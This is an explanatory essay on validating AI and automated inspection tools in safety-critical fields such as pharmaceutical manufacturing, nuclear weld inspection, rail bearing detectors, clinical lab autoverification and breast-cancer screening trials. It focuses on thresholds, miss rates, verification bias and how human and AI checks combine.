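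*Annex 22*, a draft from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, sets a similar minimum. The draft, published for consultation in July 2025, would add an annex on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer would have to measure the old process first.

An average can still hide a dangerous weakness. In a hypothetical test set, 100 vials contain particles and 20 have hairline cracks that could let in bacteria.

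| | Human inspectors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles found | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Cracks found | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All defects found | 96 of 120 (80%) | 99 of 120 (83%) |

The AI does better overall even though it misses most of the cracked vials. The draft addresses this by dividing the test data into subgroups, such as types of defect, which can have their own criteria. Each subgroup must also be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. Twenty cracked vials would be too few to show a detection rate of 90%, because even detecting all twenty would support a rate of only 86%.

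If an operator makes the decision and the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly, the draft requires monitoring of the operator's training and performance, as for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output. ENIQ requires qualification regardless of who makes the decision. Relying on the operator makes sense only if the operator also examines the vials the AI accepts.

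### Failures particular to learned models

A model has few examples of rare flaws to learn from. Elen and colleagues trained a neural network on scans of saw cuts in a flat steel plate, then tried it on a pipe section with three fatigue cracks. It flagged none of the 480 cases, and because only 128 of them contained a flaw, its accuracy was still 73%. On another pipe section, which contained both cracks and saw cuts, a network trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flawed cases with no false alarms. That good result alone would not have shown that the same training could fail on another pipe.

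ENIQ suggests treating flaw types that are under-represented in the training data as worst cases and including them in the blind trial. This helps with known types, but the trial can't be designed to cover unforeseen ones because nobody would know what specimens to make.

**Synthetic flaws.** Developers often make up for scarce examples by altering recorded flaws or creating artificial ones. In the PNNL work, shifting the images, changing their brightness and adding noise improved a group of anomaly detectors. The chance that a detector would score a randomly chosen flawed case above a randomly chosen sound one was about 60% to 98% before these changes and at least 97% afterwards.

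Using artificial flaws in the test is more controversial. The draft Annex 22 advises against generated test data and requires a full justification for any use of it. Xia and colleagues argue that properly validated physical simulation can greatly reduce the need for real specimens, and sometimes replace them. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the draft's example is generative AI, while Xia and colleagues used a simulator that calculates how X-rays pass through a weld, and the inspectors in their study were people. The danger is greatest when a model is trained and tested on output from the same generator, because it can learn quirks of the artificial flaws that real ones lack. The question is becoming more pressing because EPRI has a project to generate ultrasonic data with deep learning (Watson, 2026, *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration*).

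**Test items in the training data.** A model can score well on a test by recognising specimens it saw in training. Two scans of the same weld share its shape as well as its crack, so a model trained on one can recognise the other even when the files are kept separate. The draft Annex 22 therefore requires that physical objects in the final test normally not be used in training. It also restricts access to the test data and requires a record of how often anyone has used them.

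That record matters because repeated attempts weaken a test. Suppose a supplier submits five versions of a model to the 29-flaw test, each with a POD of 90%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 21%, compared with less than 5% for a single version. If the supplier also learns which flaws each version missed, it can use the test to train the next one.

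A worn probe, a new alloy or different lighting can produce data unlike the tool's training data, a change engineers call drift. In normal use nobody knows how many flaws the tool misses, but false alarms soon become apparent, so ENIQ recommends watching the false-alarm rate for early signs of drift.

In the weld example, doubling the false-alarm rate would add 198 flags to the usual 293, which a plant would notice. A fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80% would remove only 15 flags, a change that could easily be chance. The network that missed all 128 flawed cases raised no false alarms, so monitoring false alarms would have given no warning. The draft Annex 22 adds a more direct safeguard by requiring manufacturers to monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data the model was tested on. Seeding the line with known defects would also help, because it measures misses directly.

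The software can also change. Scilife, a supplier of quality-management software, gives the example of a routine update that replaces the model in a vial inspection system while the screen looks the same. The earlier test results don't apply to the new model.

**Scores that are not probabilities.** Many models attach a score between 0 and 1 to each result, and a score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance of a flaw. It is one only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items with that score really are flawed. Calibration can also fail when the model moves from the test set to the plant. Suppose a model is calibrated on mock-ups of which half are flawed. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a flaw. In the weld example, where only 1 weld in 100 is flawed, the same evidence gives

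9 × 1/99 = 1/11

or a chance of about 1 in 12. A model may also give high scores to data unlike anything in its training. The draft asks manufacturers to record scores during testing and to consider an "undecided" result when the score is very low, but this won't catch a model that is confidently wrong. Choosing the score at which the tool raises a flag is a separate problem.

### Fixed models and the draft Annex 22

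The draft annex applies to AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are deterministic and static, meaning that they do not learn during use. It says that generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical tasks. In less critical work, a qualified person must make sure that the output of such models is suitable.

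The case for a static model is strong, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Manufacturers can still improve a model between qualifications. ENIQ describes keeping the qualified model frozen while a second model learns from new inspection data. The second model's results are not used in inspections until it has passed its own qualification.

The case for determinism is weaker. Determinism lets investigators reproduce a result exactly, but a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time. It can also give different answers for two scans of the same weld, since the scans are never quite identical. Human inspectors are not deterministic, and engineers qualify them by measuring how often they succeed. Engineers could test a model with variable output in the same way, but they would need to run it several times on each flaw as well as test it on many flaws.

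Many respondents to the consultation wanted a more flexible rule. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports support for judging AI by its intended use and risk, without a blanket ban on particular technologies. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency began reassessing the exclusion and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide updated on 19 October, still treated the text as a consultation draft and its checklist as preparation, since no requirements had been adopted. A news item carried with Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment* reports that in early November the PIC/S committee supported setting up a group of AI experts.

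## Setting the threshold that turns a measurement into a pass or a fail

The crack detector could report either a length or only a flag. If it reports a length, such as 2.7 mm, the plant can compare it with its 3-millimetre limit, and can later tighten the limit or set a different one for another pipe. If it reports only a flag, someone has already chosen the threshold at which the flag appears, so the plant receives a measurement and a decision in one. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, so whoever set it decided how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, even if they never thought of it that way.

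### The least-cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a weld is flawed, given its scan. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A flag wastes F if the weld is sound, and leaving the weld unflagged costs M if it is flawed, so the expected costs are

flag: (1 − p) × F

no flag: p × M

Flagging is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

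If missing a flaw does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the tool should flag any weld with more than a 1% chance of a flaw. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. Harm can include injuries and delays as well as lost money. The harm of a miss is only the extra harm from missing the flaw rather than finding it, since the plant has to pay for the repair in either case.

If a missed flaw and a false alarm are treated as equally bad, the detector in the weld example is useless. A weld it flags has only a 32% chance of being flawed. Because this is below 50%, accepting all 10,000 welds without checking them would lead to fewer errors. There would be 100 errors, all of them misses, compared with 203 for the detector. A supplier who tunes a tool for the highest overall accuracy is treating both errors as equally bad, which favours a tool that flags very little when flaws are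 rare.

Suppose the supplier could also deliver the same detector with a lower threshold, at which it finds 99% of flawed welds but flags 10% of sound ones. The table gives total costs, counting one false alarm as 1.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 99 | 693 | 1,089 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 500 | 2,698 | 1,490 |

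The lower threshold avoids four misses and adds 792 false alarms, or 198 for each miss avoided. It is the better choice only if one miss is worse than 198 false alarms. More testing would make the error rates more precise, but it couldn't measure how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to skipping the unflagged scans. Reading all 9,707 to find five flaws would mean 9,702 unnecessary readings, about 1,940 per flaw. If missing a flaw is worse than doing that many unnecessary readings, inspectors should keep reading every scan, provided they would find the flaws. A reading takes minutes and a leak could shut a reactor for months, so the labour saved may not justify skipping scans in every plant.

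The formula applies to probabilities, and a score calibrated on mock-ups, half of them flawed, overstates the probability of a flaw where flaws are rarer. In a plant where 1 weld in 100 is flawed, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% chance of a flaw, which is the right threshold if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Where only 1 weld in 1,000 is flawed, the same score corresponds to a 0.1% chance, and the plant would have to raise the threshold to about 0.91 for it to correspond to a 1% chance. A supplier who fixes the threshold at 0.5 for both plants has, in effect, treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm in the first plant and 999 times as bad in the second.

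### Who decides what a miss costs

Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if no one states it and some people refuse to put a price on an injury. If a tool flags items with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, its threshold makes sense only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation can instead set a maximum miss rate and accept however many false alarms follow. That is often easier to agree on, though it involves the same trade-off.

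Suppliers know their tool's error rates best but usually know little about the consequences of an error at a particular site. They hear far more about false alarms than about misses, so a supplier who responds to complaints will tend to raise the threshold.

Operators know what a stoppage or a repeat inspection costs, and they pay for the false alarms, but other people may suffer much of the harm from a miss. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, reflects this split by calling the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The guide describes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions" outside its scope.

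A regulator can consider harm to the public, but a single threshold for every site would work badly because sites differ in how common flaws are. It seems more workable for the regulator to set the miss rate it will tolerate and for the operator to choose a threshold that meets it. The supplier would then have to leave the threshold adjustable and publish the error rates at each setting. Having someone other than the supplier control the threshold is also a safeguard.

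### Uncertainty, decision rules and guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has an established way to separate a measurement from the verdict based on it. OIML divides a test into three operations: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next. Whoever measures also states how uncertain the result is. A decision rule then determines the verdict. In metrology, this rule has to cover both where the limit lies and how uncertainty affects the verdict. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) quotes a similar definition of a decision rule from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

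Suppose that a weld may contain flaws up to 2.0 mm long, and that the detector reports one of 1.95 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mm. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the values the true length might have. If those values follow a normal distribution centred on the reading, the chance that the flaw is within the limit is

Φ((2.0 − 1.95) / 0.1) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance that the flaw is too long is therefore about 31%.

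Under the rule called simple acceptance, the weld passes because its flaw reads 1.95 mm, which is below the 2.0 mm limit. The rule is common, but a flaw that reads exactly 2.0 mm would also pass, with a 50% chance of being too long. To reduce that risk, engineers can leave a guard band, a gap between the limit for the true length and a stricter limit for the reading. A common width for the gap is twice the standard uncertainty, which makes it 0.2 mm here. The plant then accepts readings only up to 1.8 mm, so this weld fails.

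| Decision rule | Highest reading accepted | Verdict on 1.95 mm | Chance that a flaw with the highest accepted reading is too long | Implied cost of a wrong pass, if a wrong fail costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 2.00 mm | Pass | 50% | 1 |
| Guard band of 0.2 mm inside the limit | 1.80 mm | Fail | 2.3% | 43 |
| Least-cost rule with a ratio of 99 | 1.77 mm | Fail | 1% | 99 |
| Guard band of 0.2 mm outside the limit | 2.20 mm | Pass | 97.7% | 0.02 |

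The last column comes from the cost formula. The 0.2 mm guard band is twice the standard uncertainty and lies inside the limit. OIML notes that this type of guard band is the default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for deciding whether measured parts meet their specifications. A company that adopts the default acts as if a wrong pass were about 43 times as bad as a wrong fail, though it may never have considered that ratio. For the reading of 1.95 mm, failing the weld is the better choice if a wrong pass is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrong fail.

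A guard band outside the limit suits cases where a wrong accusation is the greater worry. In the guide's example, police enforce a 100 km/h limit using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 km/h or more. A safety inspector normally worries more about passing something unsafe and wants the guard band inside the limit, so a rule copied from one field to another can protect against the wrong error.

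Guard bands cost money because they reject good items. OIML gives the example of a machine that makes electrical resistors, 10 in 100 of which are out of tolerance. With a narrow guard band, an inspection catches 9 of those 10 but also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones. The alternative is to reduce the measurement uncertainty. If the weld inspection had a standard uncertainty of 0.02 mm, the same guard-band rule would accept readings up to 1.96 mm. The flaw that reads 1.95 mm would then pass, with only a 0.6% chance of being too long. A plant can also agree on a third outcome for readings near the limit, such as a second scan by another method.

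Laboratories differ in how far they account for measurement uncertainty by default. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) says the testing company uses simple acceptance and leaves uncertainty out of its verdicts unless a standard or the customer requires otherwise. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, argues in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance criteria can't by themselves define a valid decision rule. The two positions are closer in practice, because parties who use simple acceptance often cap the uncertainty as well, and electrical testing laboratories control their instruments and conditions tightly enough to treat it as negligible.

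An AI tool fits this scheme only if it reports a value and someone can state a sound uncertainty for it. A flag alone meets neither condition. The supplier could build a guard band into the flag, but unless the supplier disclosed it, a plant could not tell whether an unflagged weld had read below 2.0 mm or below 1.8 mm. Even when the tool reports a value, its uncertainty is usually estimated from test specimens. The guide assumes that engineers have corrected every significant systematic error they recognise. If a network consistently reports one kind of crack as 0.5 mm too short, and the specimens included none of that kind, a guard band of 0.2 mm is too narrow to cover the error.

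The 31% figure also applies only if little was known about the flaw before it was measured. If nearly all flaws in such welds are much shorter than 2 mm, a reading of 1.95 mm is more likely to be an overestimate, and the risk is lower than 31%.

### The East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Some of the derailed cars carried hazardous chemicals, including vinyl chloride. The train had passed three hot bearing detectors, trackside sensors that measure the infrared heat of each passing bearing. The railroad's alarm thresholds determined when the detectors, which were not AI, warned the crew.

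Norfolk Southern's rules called for the crew to stop and inspect the train if a bearing was between 170°F and 200°F hotter than the outside air, or at least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of its axle. Above 200°F, the crew had to remove the car from the train. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, gave these readings for the bearing that failed:

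| Detector | Distance from the previous detector | Temperature above outside air | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | | 38°F | No alarm |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103°F | Low-priority alert to railroad staff, none to the crew |
| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F | Critical alarm telling the crew to stop |

The crew was already slowing the train when the last alarm sounded. They braked harder, but the train derailed before it could stop safely. The NTSB found that the Salem alert did not reflect the bearing's true condition, because the design of such detectors makes misleadingly low readings likely. That error, the company's procedures and the distance between detectors together left the crew without adequate warning.

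The railroad compared a reading that tended to be too low with a fixed limit that did not allow enough for the error. It also made too little use of the values it had. Between Sebring and Salem the bearing warmed by 65°F in 11 miles, about 6°F per mile. If staff had extended that trend from Salem, they would have expected about 218°F at the next detector, well into the range that required removing the car from the train. The actual reading was even higher. This is easy to see in hindsight, and a rule based on trends would raise false alarms too, since some bearings warm up and cool down again. But staff could not do the calculation at all if the system passed on only "alarm" or "no alarm".

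AAR's *Freight rail safety actions since East Palestine*, from the railroads' trade association, reports that a car must now leave service at a reading of 170°F, down from 200°F, if staff confirm that the bearing is hotter than others. The association wanted earlier detection without too many false positives, because sound bearings can get very hot on sunny days. The new limit would not have stopped the train at Salem, where the reading was 103°F. Under another rule, a car must leave service if a bearing is 95°F hotter than its partner on the same axle. That rule would have applied at Salem only if the partner was no more than 8°F above the outside air, which is unlikely for a bearing in a moving train.

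Trend analysis looks more promising for a case like this one. The largest railroads used to rely entirely on their own algorithms to spot bearings that were heating up, but they now also use a common one and share its alerts. Trains' *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* reports that Railinc, the industry's data company, compared 150 of the railroads' algorithms to find the most effective. Neither the magazine nor the association gives the common algorithm's miss rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell what trade-off the railroads chose.

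Railroads still choose their own thresholds. In March 2023 the Federal Railroad Administration (2023), the US rail safety regulator, recommended that they evaluate their inspection thresholds and consider real-time trend analysis. Its *Second Supplement to Safety Advisory 2023–01* (2024) repeated the advice and urged railroads to combine data from different kinds of detector. Neither document created a requirement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a proposed law, says that the Department of Transportation neither requires detectors nor has a rule on when their readings should stop a train.

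The bill would require hot bearing detectors every 15 miles on average, compared with a voluntary average of 25, and would let the department make railroads stop trains when detectors find a fault. Spacing matters as much as the threshold here. On the straight-line estimate, a detector 15 miles past Salem would have read about 193°F, enough for a stop and inspection under Norfolk Southern's existing rules. In July 2026, Ogozalek and Marquette reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that a Senate committee chair was leaning against attaching a rail safety measure to a highway bill extension. In October, the News and Sentinel editorial *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026) complained that Congress had still not acted.

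Railroads are installing AI that raises the same question. AAR describes trackside portals that take thousands of images of each passing car, analyse them for possible defects and flag some for experts to review. With so many images, even a tiny false-alarm rate would produce more flags than the experts could review, so railroads will be under pressure to set the thresholds high.

### Automatic release of laboratory results

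At a railroad, someone still has to act on an alarm, but in many clinical laboratories a blood test result that raises no alarm goes straight into the patient's record, where a doctor may act on it within minutes. Laboratories call this autoverification. An analyser measures, for example, the potassium in a sample, and software then checks whether the result is plausible enough to release. If the result passes every rule, the software releases it without any laboratory worker looking at it.

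The rules are mostly simple comparisons. The software holds a result for a person to review if, for instance:

- the analyser reported a fault, or its latest quality-control sample was out of range;
- the value is outside the range that the analyser can measure reliably, or is so extreme that staff must telephone the doctor;
- something in the sample could distort the test, such as burst red blood cells, which release potassium;
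- the value differs too much from the patient's previous one, a comparison known as a delta check;
- two results make an unlikely pair.

Very high potassium with very low calcium is a well-known example of an unlikely pair of results. Some collection tubes contain a potassium salt that stops blood from clotting by binding its calcium. If a little of that salt gets into the wrong tube, it produces this pattern in a healthy patient's results. Either value might pass on its own, so the laboratory needs a rule that covers the two together.

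Each rule has a threshold, and together the thresholds determine how many results people must review. Krasowski and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, reported that their laboratory released 99.5% of its results automatically. At that rate, staff would review 50 of every 10,000 results. This figure measures saved labour, and a laboratory could raise it by widening every limit. A wrong result that passes the rules is hard to discover because nobody in the laboratory has read it. To judge the thresholds, the laboratory also needs to know how many errors they let through, for example by feeding in results it knows to be wrong.

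Holding every doubtful result isn't safe either. A held result may wait for a busy technologist while an emergency department patient needs treatment, so a false alarm can harm the patient as well as waste time. Under the cost formula, a laboratory might reasonably hold fewer urgent results than routine ones at the same level of doubt, or have staff review the urgent ones first.

Machine-learning versions replace some of the separate limits with a model that evaluates many results together. *Using machine learning to develop an autoverification system in a clinical biochemistry laboratory* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that combines the best three of several models trained on reports covering 52 tests. In a blind comparison with experienced staff, the system passed about 90% of reports, with a false-negative rate of about 1 in 1,000. This is stronger evidence that the system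 rarely passed reports staff would have stopped than that the released results were right, since staff can miss the same errors.

Researchers can avoid that problem by creating the errors themselves, so that they know which samples are wrong. In *Using Machine Learning-Based Multianalyte Delta Checks to Detect Wrong Blood in Tube Errors*, Rosenbaum and Baron (2018) simulated mix-ups in which one patient's blood carries another patient's label. A model that compared several tests with the patient's earlier results detected the swaps much better than a delta check on any single test. But real mix-ups are rare, so even a good model would raise many false alarms for each mix-up it caught, and the laboratory would still have to decide how many repeat blood samples it would accept to catch one.

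## When the AI's result decides what people examine

The rules that release laboratory results automatically also determine which results staff read. In the same way, an AI used for triage determines whether an item gets two readers, one reader, a quick glance or no human attention. If some items get less scrutiny than before, the AI is replacing an existing check, and aviation's rules can require a stricter qualification for that use.

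### How misses combine

Suppose an inspector working alone would miss 10 of the 100 flawed welds in the weld example, twice as many as the AI. If the inspector examines only flagged scans, 5 flawed welds never come up for inspection. The inspector then wrongly clears 10% of the other 95, so the total is

5 + 9.5 = 14.5

missed flaws in 100. Under this "AND" rule, the two together do worse than either would alone.

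When an AI and an inspector both examine every weld and either can reject it, a flaw escapes only if both miss it. If the AI misses 5% of flaws, the inspector misses 10%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of flaws escape (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). But errors are rarely independent, because a tight crack that returns a weak echo is hard for both software and people to detect. If the inspector misses half of the flaws that the AI misses, 2.5% escape, five times as many.

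The table compares the arrangements on the assumptions that the inspector misses a total of 10 flaws in each column and, working alone, would reject 1% of sound welds.

| Arrangement | Flaws missed, independent errors | Flaws missed, overlapping errors | Sound welds rejected | Scans the inspector reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 10 | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |
| AI alone | 5 | 5 | 198 | 0 |
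| Inspector reads only flagged scans | 14.5 | 12.5 | 2 | 293 |
| Both examine everything, either can reject | 0.5 | 2.5 | 295 | 10,000 |

Overlap makes an additional check less useful but makes triage less harmful. If a is the AI's miss rate, h the inspector's, and o the share of flaws that both miss, the combined miss rates are

both examine everything: o

inspector reads only flagged scans: a + h − o

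Since o can't be larger than a, the miss rate under triage can't be lower than h. Triage therefore never finds more flaws than the inspector would find alone, unless it makes the inspector better at reading the scans it flags. For triage to find as many flaws here, the inspector would have to miss no more than about 5.3% of the flagged flaws, instead of 10%. That is possible, because the inspector has much more time for each scan when there are 293 instead of 10,000, though a flag can also change how a person judges an echo.

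Triage does much less damage if somebody still reads the unflagged items. Suppose the plant normally has two inspectors read every scan, each missing 10% of flaws independently, and rejects a weld if either objects. One flaw in 100 escapes. If the second inspector reads only flagged scans, the number rises to

95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.45

while the number of readings falls from 20,000 to 10,293. If nobody reads the unflagged scans, 5.95 flaws escape. Dropping the second reader from those scans costs about half a flaw, and dropping the last reader costs another 4.5.

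### Why the tool can look perfect

If technicians examine only the welds an AI flags, they will not learn about the flaws it misses. Suppose a plant's welds contain 100 flaws and the AI finds 95. Technicians cut open every flagged weld and confirm those 95, so the AI's apparent sensitivity, the share of known flaws it found, is 100%. If the AI deteriorated and found only 80, technicians would know of only those 80, and the apparent sensitivity would still be 100%.

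Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when the test result affects which items get a definitive check. The bias is worse if the follow-up is only an inspector's opinion. An inspector who wrongly clears 10% of flagged flaws turns 9 or 10 correct flags into recorded false alarms. If the supplier later trained a new model on these records, 14 or 15 flawed welds would count as sound. The errors stay hidden unless somebody audits unflagged welds or one of the missed flaws causes a leak.

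Breast screening has a partial remedy, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect it and before the next one is due. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Someone looking only at cancers found by screening would have concluded that the update was a clear improvement and that the program gave few cancers a low score.

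The same figures show that radiologists and the AI tend to miss the same cancers. If their errors were independent, the AI would give its top score about equally often to the cancers radiologists had found and to those they had missed. Some of the overlap was unavoidable, because a tumour may be invisible on the mammogram or may not have started growing. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37. Still, the AI in Norway gave its top score to nearly half of the interval cancers, which is a good reason to use such scores to choose which mammograms get more scrutiny, as well as which get less.

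### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

Researchers randomised 105,934 women in a trial of AI-supported mammography screening and excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

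| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group. They found the extra cancers without recalling many more healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants. In that analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

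The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the result met that limit. This is strong evidence that the new arrangement was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but weak evidence that it was better.

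The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because the researchers calculated it as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a deadly one. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within about two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives a more optimistic interpretation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That fits with catching dangerous cancers early, but small invasive tumours can also be slow-growing.

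In the weld example, removing the second reader from unflagged scans could only increase misses. MASAI found more cancers with fewer readings, so something must have made the remaining readings better. Two plausible explanations are the AI's marks and the readers' knowledge that a mammogram had a high score. Because the trial introduced the triage and the marks together, it can't show how triage would perform alone. A screening programme that copied the reduction in readers but left out the marks would be relying on evidence about a different system.

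Other trials have used AI scores only to add scrutiny. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This combination did better than conventional double reading. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports on ScreenTrustMRI, which invited women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Half of those who joined got an MRI scan. The scans found about 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, nearly four times the rate in an earlier trial that selected women by breast density. If the AI wrongly gave a woman a low score in either trial, she still got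 the screening she would have had without the AI.

### PRAIM and images that nobody reads

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI labelled more than half of the images as normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the AI rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

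In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They also recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. PRAIM was much larger than MASAI and took place in everyday practice, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI, so the two groups of images may have differed. The researchers adjusted for who read each image and how the AI had rated it, which removes the most obvious differences but perhaps not all. They had no interval-cancer results, so PRAIM provides less evidence than MASAI about the cancers radiologists missed.

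The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Radiologists also sent about 8,000 of the images labelled normal for further discussion, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. As a rough estimate, if nobody had read the images labelled normal, the programme would have missed these 20 cancers, a little over 1% of the roughly 1,750 in the AI group. It would also have avoided more than half of the reading and nearly 1,900 unnecessary recalls.

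The true loss could be higher, because radiologists knew which images carried the normal label, spent much less time on them and may have overlooked cancers there. The study can't show whether they spent less time because of the label or because the images were easy to read. Without data on interval cancers, nobody can count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed among these images. This is verification bias again, but in a milder form, since radiologists looked at every image.

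In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that writes the final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality. It leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. A hospital can reduce the risk of missed abnormalities by having such software clear only the images it rates as most clearly normal. This saves less work, and radiologists still don't check the cleared images, so they won't catch any abnormality the software misses in them.

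### Automated track inspection

In US rail, the dispute is over how often people should look at the track. Federal rules require inspectors to check most busy main lines by eye twice a week. Railroads also run track geometry measurement systems, which use sensors on trains or other rail vehicles to measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. Much of this equipment is conventional, but railroads increasingly add AI. Jefferies (2026), the head of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), told a Senate subcommittee that Union Pacific scanned 644,000 miles of track with cameras, lasers and other sensors in 2025, and that AI software searches the data for subtle changes.

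In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let railroads cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month if they measured track geometry monthly. Gordon (2025) set out the industry's evidence in *TGMS Waiver Petition*. A court had cited an FRA finding that automated inspection at the railroad BNSF identified 200 defects for every one that people found. On track in earlier pilot programmes and waivers, geometry defects had fallen from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. Fewer visual inspections would also expose fewer workers to passing trains. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that the geometry defect rate fell by 63% on a BNSF route and the track defect rate fell nearly fivefold on a Norfolk Southern route.

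These results are good evidence for measuring track often and repairing the defects found, but they do little to support sending out fewer inspectors. The pilots added automated measurement while also changing visual inspections, and the FRA later noted that several railroads never went below the required number of visual inspections. The falling defect rates also cover only the defects the system measures.

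Unions say that the automated track inspection system does not measure most types of defect. Transportation Trades Department's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from a federation of transport unions, says the system covers 6 of the 23 types that inspectors can find (26%). The others include broken rails, rotten ties and washouts, where water has carried away the ground under the track. The industry accepts part of this. Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) lists vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the parts that let wheels cross another rail) among the things that people inspect best.

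The 26% is the share of defect types that the system can measure. Some types are much more common than others, so the figure doesn't support the claim, in a union publication quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), that the system can find only 26% of defects. It also doesn't show what share of derailments the system could prevent. But the system misses every defect of the types it can't measure, so for those it can't make up for a missing inspector.

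With fewer inspections, the main effect is then that defects are found later. If a defect appears at a random time and the next inspector always spots it, it stays in the track for an average of 1.75 days with evenly spaced inspections twice a week, 3.5 days with weekly inspections and about 7.6 days with two a month. Gordon argued that longer gaps are acceptable because the conditions that geometry systems don't detect develop more slowly. That may be true of rotting ties, but a washout can happen overnight. Railroads make special inspections in severe weather, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

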